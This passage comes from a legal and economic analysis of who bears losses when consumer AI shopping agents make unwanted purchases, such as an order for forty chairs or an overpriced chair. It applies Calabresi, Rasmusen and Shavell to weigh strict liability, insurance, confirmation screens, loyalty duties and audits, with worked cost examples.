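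Upgrades can also change a bias without removing it. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row of Allouah and colleagues' page to the top row. None of these studies tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 for bias toward page positions or first offers, so it is unclear how much of either bias remains.

### Losses in live use

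There appear to be no public figures on how often customers' agents buy the wrong thing in live use, or how much this costs the customers. The nearest source is *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), which bases its fraud cases on totals from a live payment system in which nobody can reverse a completed payment. The benchmark measures how well software detects improper charges, not how much users lose.

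Failure rates from experiments don't show how often agents fail in real purchases, because researchers choose how often to set a trap. In Chen and colleagues' tests, agents paid about 48% of repeat charges. If one real seller in a thousand tried to charge twice, agents with that failure rate would pay twice in roughly one purchase in 2,000. A product's position on the page could affect many more purchases, because it can influence an agent's choice even when every seller is honest.

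## Do these rules give deployers enough reason to make agents do what principals want?

A company that offers a shopping agent decides how much to spend on making it reliable. It can run a better model, have the agent compare more products before each purchase, or block an order for forty chairs when the customer asked for one. All of this costs money, and the company has less reason to pay for it if its customers bear the losses.

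| Case | Who first bears the loss | What can move it | Who could have prevented it most cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printers at S$66 | The seller, which had accepted the orders | The buyers' knowledge of the mistake | The seller, with an alert for extreme price changes |
| Air Canada's chatbot | The customer, who paid full fare | A careless statement and reasonable reliance on it | The airline, by checking the chatbot against its own policy page |
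| Quoine v B2C2 | The borrowers, in principle | B2C2's knowledge of the mistake; in the event, Quoine's breach of its own terms | Quoine, with a balance check or a price limit |
| The $31.43 eggs | The user | A card dispute or a voluntary refund | OpenAI, by requiring approval before payment |
| Forty chairs, US consumer | The buyer | What the dealer knew or had reason to know; perhaps UETA's right to cancel | The agent's deployer, with a quantity check; sometimes the dealer, with a phone call |
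| Forty chairs, EU consumer | The buyer | The 14-day right of withdrawal, which moves most of it to the dealer | The same as for a US consumer |
| Forty chairs, firm with its own agent | The firm | The dealer's knowledge, or a contract term | The firm; sometimes the dealer |
| One chair at $295 | The buyer | Almost nothing in the US; the right of withdrawal in the EU | The deployer, by comparing equal products |

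Air Canada and Quoine both had to pay for errors that they could have prevented cheaply. When a consumer's shopping agent makes an error, the deployer could usually have prevented it most cheaply, but the loss falls first on the consumer and is seldom passed on to the deployer.

### The cheapest avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, explain that he wanted to minimise the total cost of accidents, precautions, spreading risk and running the courts. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed that a court ask which party was best placed both to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on that comparison.

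Calabresi's test is simpler than asking whether someone was negligent. Under an American formula from 1947, a person is negligent if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. If an order has a 1% chance of being a $3,900 mistake, the expected loss is $39, so a $5 phone call from the dealer to check it is worth making. Under Calabresi's test, a court only has to find the party who should have done this calculation, without doing it itself.

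Rasmusen (1995), in *The Economics of Agency Law and Contract Formation*, analysed human agents who make contracts their principals do not want. In his model, the chance of an error depends on how much care the principal and the seller each take. The seller has no reason to question a strange order if courts always enforce the contract, and the principal has no reason to choose a competent agent if courts always cancel it. Splitting the loss does not generally solve the problem. Both sides take the right amount of care if courts enforce the contract unless the seller was careless. The seller then has to be careful to keep the sale, and the principal still bears the loss from errors that a careful seller would miss.

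In one of Rasmusen's examples, a seller lists a refrigerator at $400, and a buyer's agent offers $700 for slightly faster delivery. The seller knows that the buyer would not value the speed at $300, so the seller can prevent this mistake most easily and should not be able to enforce the deal. If the agent had paid $450, the seller could not easily have recognised a mistake, and the buyer should bear the loss. By the same reasoning, a dealer should sometimes bear the loss from version A, the order for forty chairs, but not from version B, the purchase of one chair at $295 when an equally good one costs $240.

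Rasmusen thought the principal should usually bear the loss because the principal selects the agent, instructs it, monitors it, and can spread the cost of testing it over many transactions. A consumer with a shopping agent still gives the instructions, but the deployer does most of the rest, and can test the software once for millions of customers. Rasmusen assumed that the agent would not pay, which left only the principal and the seller to share the loss. For an AI agent, this assumption leaves out the deployer, the company with the most control.

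Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, consider the case for making AI providers bear the loss. Users may be unable to tell whether an agent has a defect, or to fix one they find.

### How much a deployer will spend on checks

The standard economic model of accidents, as Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, sets it out, has one party choosing how much to spend on care. Adapted to a shopping agent, the deployer chooses its spending on checks, x, to minimise

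x + s·p(x)·L

where p(x) is the chance of a deviation, which falls as the deployer spends more, L is the loss from a deviation, and s is the share of that loss that the deployer bears. The deployer keeps spending until another dollar of checks would save it only a dollar of its own expected losses. If s is 1, it takes everyone's losses into account. If s is 0, it spends nothing on checks, at least for fear of having to pay.

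Suppose an agent makes 10,000 purchases and 2% of them are like version B, costing the buyer $55 each. Checks costing $6,000 would cut the rate to 0.5%. They would prevent 150 errors and save buyers $8,250, so they are worth buying if all of that loss counts.

| The deployer's position | Its cost without checks | Its cost with checks | Does it buy them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bears the whole loss | $11,000 | $8,750 | Yes |
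| Bears 20% of the loss | $2,200 | $6,550 | No |
| Must refund every error, but users notice only half | $5,500 | $7,375 | No |

The deployer buys these checks only if it bears at least 73% of the loss. A rule that requires full refunds can therefore fail if users miss too many errors and so don't claim refunds for them.

The usual economic remedy, Shavell explains, is to multiply damages by 1/q when a company has to pay for only a fraction q of the harm it causes, which restores the incentive. For a $55 overpayment, the deployer would pay $110 per reported error if users notice half the errors, and $1,100 if they notice one in twenty. Few courts would award $1,100 for a $55 loss. New York's triple damages would be enough if a third of buyers noticed and claimed, but they are available only for wilful deception.

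A provider whose liability is capped still has reason to buy a check that costs less than the liability it prevents. Suppose the agent also orders forty chairs by mistake twice in 10,000 purchases, and the provider's terms cap its liability to each customer at $240. The two customers lose $7,800 in total but can recover only $480. The provider would still buy a $300 quantity check that prevented both errors. This may partly explain why the best models now almost never exceed a stated budget, even though the law makes their providers pay so little when they do.

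### When one side's loss is the other side's gain

Part of the extra $55 the buyer pays goes to sellers as profit, so that part is not a loss to society. Suppose the $295 chair costs $20 more to make than the $240 one and is no better. Then $20 is wasted work and material, and the other $35 is extra profit for sellers.

If every error is like this, the checks save society $20 on each of 150 errors, or $3,000, which is less than their $6,000 cost. A deployer that bore the whole $55 per error would buy them anyway and leave society $3,000 worse off. The checks would be worth buying only if each error wasted at least $40.

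Rasmusen argues that the extra $300 for the refrigerator is "just a transfer" to the seller, so a buyer who had to pay it in full would spend too much on avoiding such mistakes. He suggests that a court that holds the buyer to the deal should award only what the seller spent in reliance on it. That might be almost nothing if the seller has not yet delivered the refrigerator.

In *Mutual and Unilateral Mistake in Contract Law*, Rasmusen and Ayres (1993) distinguish contracts from car accidents because a court can often undo a sale, but nobody can undo a collision. They would allow a court to cancel a sale when the goods are worth less to the buyer than to the seller and cancelling costs little. They would normally let the sale stand if both sides would still gain from the trade at some price.

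The forty chairs meet this test. Suppose the dealer pays $220 for each chair and earns $60 by selling it at $280. The buyer can resell each of the thirty-nine unwanted chairs for $180, so she loses $3,900, of which $2,340 is the dealer's profit. The remaining $1,560 is waste, because chairs worth $220 each to the dealer go to people who pay $180. Returning the thirty-nine chairs costs $15 each, or $585, so undoing the sale saves a net $975. There is much less reason to cancel the sale of the $295 chair, because the buyer wanted a chair and got a good one.

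In Quoine, the Singapore Court of Appeal upheld trades in which almost all of B2C2's gain was a transfer. The borrowers, and then Quoine, faced a large loss, but no bitcoin or ether disappeared. Society would therefore have gained little from expensive precautions against such trades, though Quoine could have added a balance check cheaply.

Rasmusen and Ayres call this kind of risk artificial. If a misplaced decimal point enriches one trader at another's expense, a court can remove both the loss and the windfall by cancelling the trade, whereas somebody has to bear the loss when a house burns down. They would sometimes let a person profit from the other side's ignorance to reward useful research, such as a survey that finds minerals under a piece of land. That reason doesn't apply to Maxime Boonen, who learned nothing about the value of ether by choosing a fallback price of 10 bitcoin.

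On economic grounds, the better result in Quoine would have been to cancel the trades and compensate B2C2 for any loss from relying on them. B2C2 could have suffered such a loss because its software had already resold some of the bitcoin.

This argument has limits. Rasmusen and Ayres point out that when buyers must live with their mistakes, sellers have a reason to cause more of them. If sellers spend $25 per error on page designs that mislead agents, each error wastes $45 instead of $20. Checks that made those designs useless would then save $6,750 and be worth their $6,000 cost. A transfer can also be unfair even if it wastes nothing. Pardolesi and Tassone note that Calabresi himself wanted courts to weigh economic welfare together with justice and fairness.

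### Where deployers already have a reason to take care

A firm that runs its own purchasing agent bears its own losses. If the agent orders forty chairs, the firm must keep them, resell them or persuade the dealer to take them back. The firm is in the top row of the spending table, and the law does not need to give it any further reason to buy the checks. It may overlook many small overpayments, but it owns the purchase records and can compare them with market prices.

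Sellers that use their own agents are in a similar position. Desai and Riedl mention an entrepreneur whose AI tools sometimes quoted customers the wrong price. He honoured those prices and kept testing the software to prevent more errors. He may have been protecting his reputation, but a seller that has to honour believable errors would also have good reason to test its software.

Reputation can also give companies that offer agents to consumers a reason to take care. According to Shavell, if customers know exactly how risky a product is, they pay less for a risky one, so the manufacturer takes the right amount of care even without liability. In the example, an unchecked agent costs its user an average of $1.10 per purchase in errors, and a checked one costs 27.5 cents. An informed user would pay up to 82.5 cents more per purchase for the checked agent, which is more than the 60 cents the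 checks cost.

This works best for mistakes like version A. A customer who receives forty chairs will complain, post photographs and perhaps change providers. A provider with a valuable brand could lose far more than the $240 it owes under its terms.

Contracts can fill other gaps. A firm and its regular supplier can agree that no order for more than five chairs counts until a person confirms it. Quoine added a power to cancel abnormal trades five months after the trades that cost it money. Gabison and Xian, drawing on the economist Ronald Coase, argue that providers and users could allocate these risks by contract, but that legislators and courts must first clarify who is liable when there is no contract. In the United States, this is still unsettled for the most common case, since commentators disagree about whether UETA lets a consumer cancel her own agent's mistake.

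The present rules are fairly good for businesses that deploy agents for themselves and can negotiate with the firms they deal with. These businesses need clearer default rules and records more than they need new liability.

### Errors that cost the deployer nothing

The argument from reputation depends on customers noticing their agents' errors. The buyer of the $295 chair sees a purchase within her limit and has no reason to complain. The Anthropic employees whose agents got them worse prices were as satisfied with their deals as those who got better prices. A provider that spent $6,000 on preventing such errors would have to raise its prices without customers noticing any improvement.

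These customers also cannot protect themselves by contract, because a provider's standard terms are not negotiable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's work to the many companies behind an AI agent and warns that any party that could reduce the harm but bears none of it will spend too little on prevention. Providers of consumer shopping agents fit this description well. A provider may even gain from an error if the seller pays it a commission.

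Rules that require the buyer to prove the seller actually knew of a mistake also give the seller a reason not to look for mistakes. Suppose the dealer suspects that an order for forty chairs is a mistake. A phone call would cost $5, but if the buyer says she wanted one chair, the dealer loses $2,340 in profit. If the dealer never examines its orders, it has nothing to suspect and will probably keep the money.

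Automation makes it easier for a firm to avoid knowing that an order is wrong, because staff who never see the order can't know. The majority's rule in Quoine covers deliberate traps but does little about inattention.

A test of what the dealer should have known is much better. If a reasonable dealer would have questioned forty chairs going to a private house, this dealer loses the sale whether or not it looked, and may also have to pay the freight, so the $5 phone call is worth making. This test is close to the rule in Rasmusen's model that gives both sides a reason to take care, and it is available under American law and Article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law. But it gives the deployer of the buyer's agent no reason to act unless the buyer can pass her remaining loss on to that deployer.

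The present rules therefore give deployers too little reason to prevent consumers' losses, especially small ones. Deployers still should not spend without limit to eliminate these losses, because part of each loss is a transfer to someone else rather than waste, and some checks cost more than the waste they prevent.

### Strict liability and insurance

The most direct reform would make the deployer pay for its agent's deviations, no matter how careful the deployer had been. This would work well in version A, because the buyer could show that she asked for one chair. The deployer would then have to pay her $3,900 or arrange for the dealer to take the chairs back. The second option is cheaper, so the law should let the deployer choose it.

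For version B, strict liability would help only the few buyers who noticed the cheaper chair and could show that it was equally good. Even if half of buyers did, the deployer in the example would still not buy the checks. A rule that makes the deployer pay only when it was negligent could do slightly better. A deployer that ran the checks would then owe nothing for the 50 remaining errors, so it would buy the checks if users noticed at least 55% of errors, compared with 73% under strict liability. This advantage disappears if a court makes a negligent deployer pay only for the errors the checks would have caught. A court would also have to decide how many checks are reasonable.

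Strict liability can also discourage companies from doing too much of something risky. Shavell shows that a company can avoid negligence liability by being careful and still do too much of it. For example, a provider might carefully test an agent that books complicated holidays and release it even though many errors remain. Under strict liability, the provider would have to charge enough to cover the losses from those errors, and might decide to offer only hotel bookings.

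The main cost of strict liability for small errors is administrative. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that a victim receives. A contested refund of $55 would therefore cost at least $110 in total, so strict liability makes sense here only if refunds are nearly automatic. But automatic refunds invite abuse by people who regret a purchase and blame the agent. Users who expect a refund may also write careless instructions. To discourage this, the law could refuse compensation to users whose requests were unreasonably vague.

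Providers may object, as Gabison and Xian note, that they cannot anticipate how people will use their agents and do not want to take on risks they cannot quantify. This objection is serious for an agent that controls machinery but weaker for one that makes purchases, because the provider can limit the size of each order and so knows roughly the most it could have to refund.

Two recent proposals would make liability depend on whether the agent stayed within its permitted limits. *Delegation Rights* (2026) would make the provider responsible when an agent acts outside the scope of its permission, and the user responsible for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding a required warning. *Resourced Authority* (2026) models a deployer that posts a bond and loses money from it when someone verifies that an authorised agent has caused harm. The deployer's liability is capped at the bond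 if the agent stays within its authorised limits and uncapped if it doesn't.

*Delegation Rights* and *Resourced Authority* would both treat buying forty chairs as a clear breach of a one-chair limit and give the deployer a strong reason to prevent it. The $295 chair is within the limits. Under *Delegation Rights*, the provider would probably owe nothing for it unless the provider had made misleading claims about the agent. Under *Resourced Authority*, someone would first have to verify the harm. A bond also ties up money that a small company may not have.

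Insurance could help a small provider pay for version A, whether or not the law required it. In Shavell's model, insurance need not weaken the incentive to take care if the insurer can see what the provider does. In the example, an insurer that could see whether the provider had the checks would charge about $2,750 with them and $11,000 without them, plus its own costs. The provider would then spend $6,000 on the checks to save $8,250 in premiums. If the insurer could not see the checks, it would charge every provider the same, and a fully insured provider would have no reason to buy them. Insurers usually respond by covering only part of the loss.

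Wagman argues that clear liability rules would create a market for this insurance, because companies can price a risk once they know who bears it. But an insurer will charge providers very little for errors like version B, since almost nobody claims for them, so it has no reason to reward providers that prevent them. *Delegation Rights* suggests that high-risk providers might need insurance or a bond before they could operate. That would protect buyers from a provider's bankruptcy but make it harder for new companies to compete.

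### Obvious errors and confirmation screens

Courts or legislatures could also adopt Mance's approach in Quoine and undo any transaction that both sides would have recognised as a mistake if they had seen it. This would probably release the buyer from an order of forty chairs for delivery to a private house, but not the buyer of the $295 chair.

The cost falls on sellers, who lose sales they thought were final and may have paid for delivery. If the dealer bears all of this, the buyer's side has less reason to prevent mistakes. A better version would follow the German rule and make the buyer pay an innocent dealer's wasted expenses. At $15 per chair each way, undoing the sale of thirty-nine chairs would cost her $1,170, which is much less than $3,900 but enough to make her care which agent she uses. If she could recover the $1,170 from the deployer, which could have prevented the order, the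 deployer would also have a reason to prevent such mistakes.

Mandatory confirmation is meant to prevent the error. A screen that shows "40 chairs, $11,200" would stop version A if the buyer read it. For 10,000 purchases at thirty seconds each, users would spend about 83 hours on confirmations, worth $1,667 at $20 an hour. That is well below the $7,800 saved by preventing two errors of $3,900, but confirmation prevents them only if people keep reading. Asking for confirmation only when an order is unusual would save most of the time and make people more likely to pay attention.

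When confirmation fails to stop an unwanted purchase, a buyer who tapped "approve" without reading also loses most of her arguments for making someone else pay. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* criticises leaving the person who approves the last step exposed to liability while the designer of the faulty component is not. A legislature that requires confirmation should therefore not let the buyer's approval excuse the provider entirely. The case for keeping the provider liable is strongest when the provider shows so many routine screens that nobody could read them all.

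For version B, the screen would have to show more than the order. Desai and Riedl suggest that agents explain themselves before they act, so that users can stop a bad decision. If the screen also said "A similar chair is available for $240", the buyer could choose between them. This would work only if the agent found the alternative and reported it accurately.

### Loyalty duties and audits

A duty of loyalty would not help with an honest malfunction like version A. Its effect on version B depends on why the agent chose the $295 chair. If it did so because of a secret commission of $14.75, the provider could owe the buyer the same $69.75 that a disloyal human shopper would owe. If the agent merely tended to pick products at the top of the page, the duty would not help, because nobody was disloyal.

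Wagman compares this duty to the disclosure and best-interest rules for brokers and financial advisers. The main drawback is that providers could lose some of the payments from sellers that fund free agents and would have to charge users instead. Enforcement is also difficult. If regulators or users discover one secret commission in ten, a provider that only has to return those discovered keeps the other nine. By Shavell's formula, the penalty for each discovered commission would have to be at least $147.50 to make the practice unprofitable.

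Better records would make all these duties easier to enforce. PYMNTS reports that a bank may see how much an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. A signed mandate could provide the missing information for version A, but version B also requires a record of the alternatives the agent saw.

Records alone don't help a buyer who never suspects anything, so someone else has to examine them. Shavell argues that lawsuits work well when victims naturally know how they were harmed, and that regulation or a tax may work better when the state has to look for the harm. The $295 chair is an example of the second case, because its buyer doesn't suspect any harm.

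Suppose an auditor spends $4 examining each of 500 purchases chosen at random from the 10,000, for a total of $2,000. The audit would find about ten overpayments at an error rate of 2%, and two or three at 0.5%. A regulator could use the result to estimate the total overpayments and charge the deployer for all of them, including those no user noticed. At $55 per error, the expected charge would be $11,000 without the checks and $2,750 with them, so the deployer would buy the checks.

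This is the only remedy of these that reliably reaches ordinary cases of version B, but it has drawbacks beyond the auditor's time. The deployer would have to store a detailed, sensitive history of what people buy. Auditors would have to decide whether two chairs were equally good, and providers would contest close cases. A sample of 500 can also be unrepresentative by chance, so a regulator should look at several audits before imposing a large charge.

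The regulator would also have to choose the right charge. If it wanted to prevent waste but not transfers, it would charge $20 per error. The deployer's expected bill would be $4,000 without the checks and $1,000 with them, so it would buy the checks only if they cost less than $3,000.
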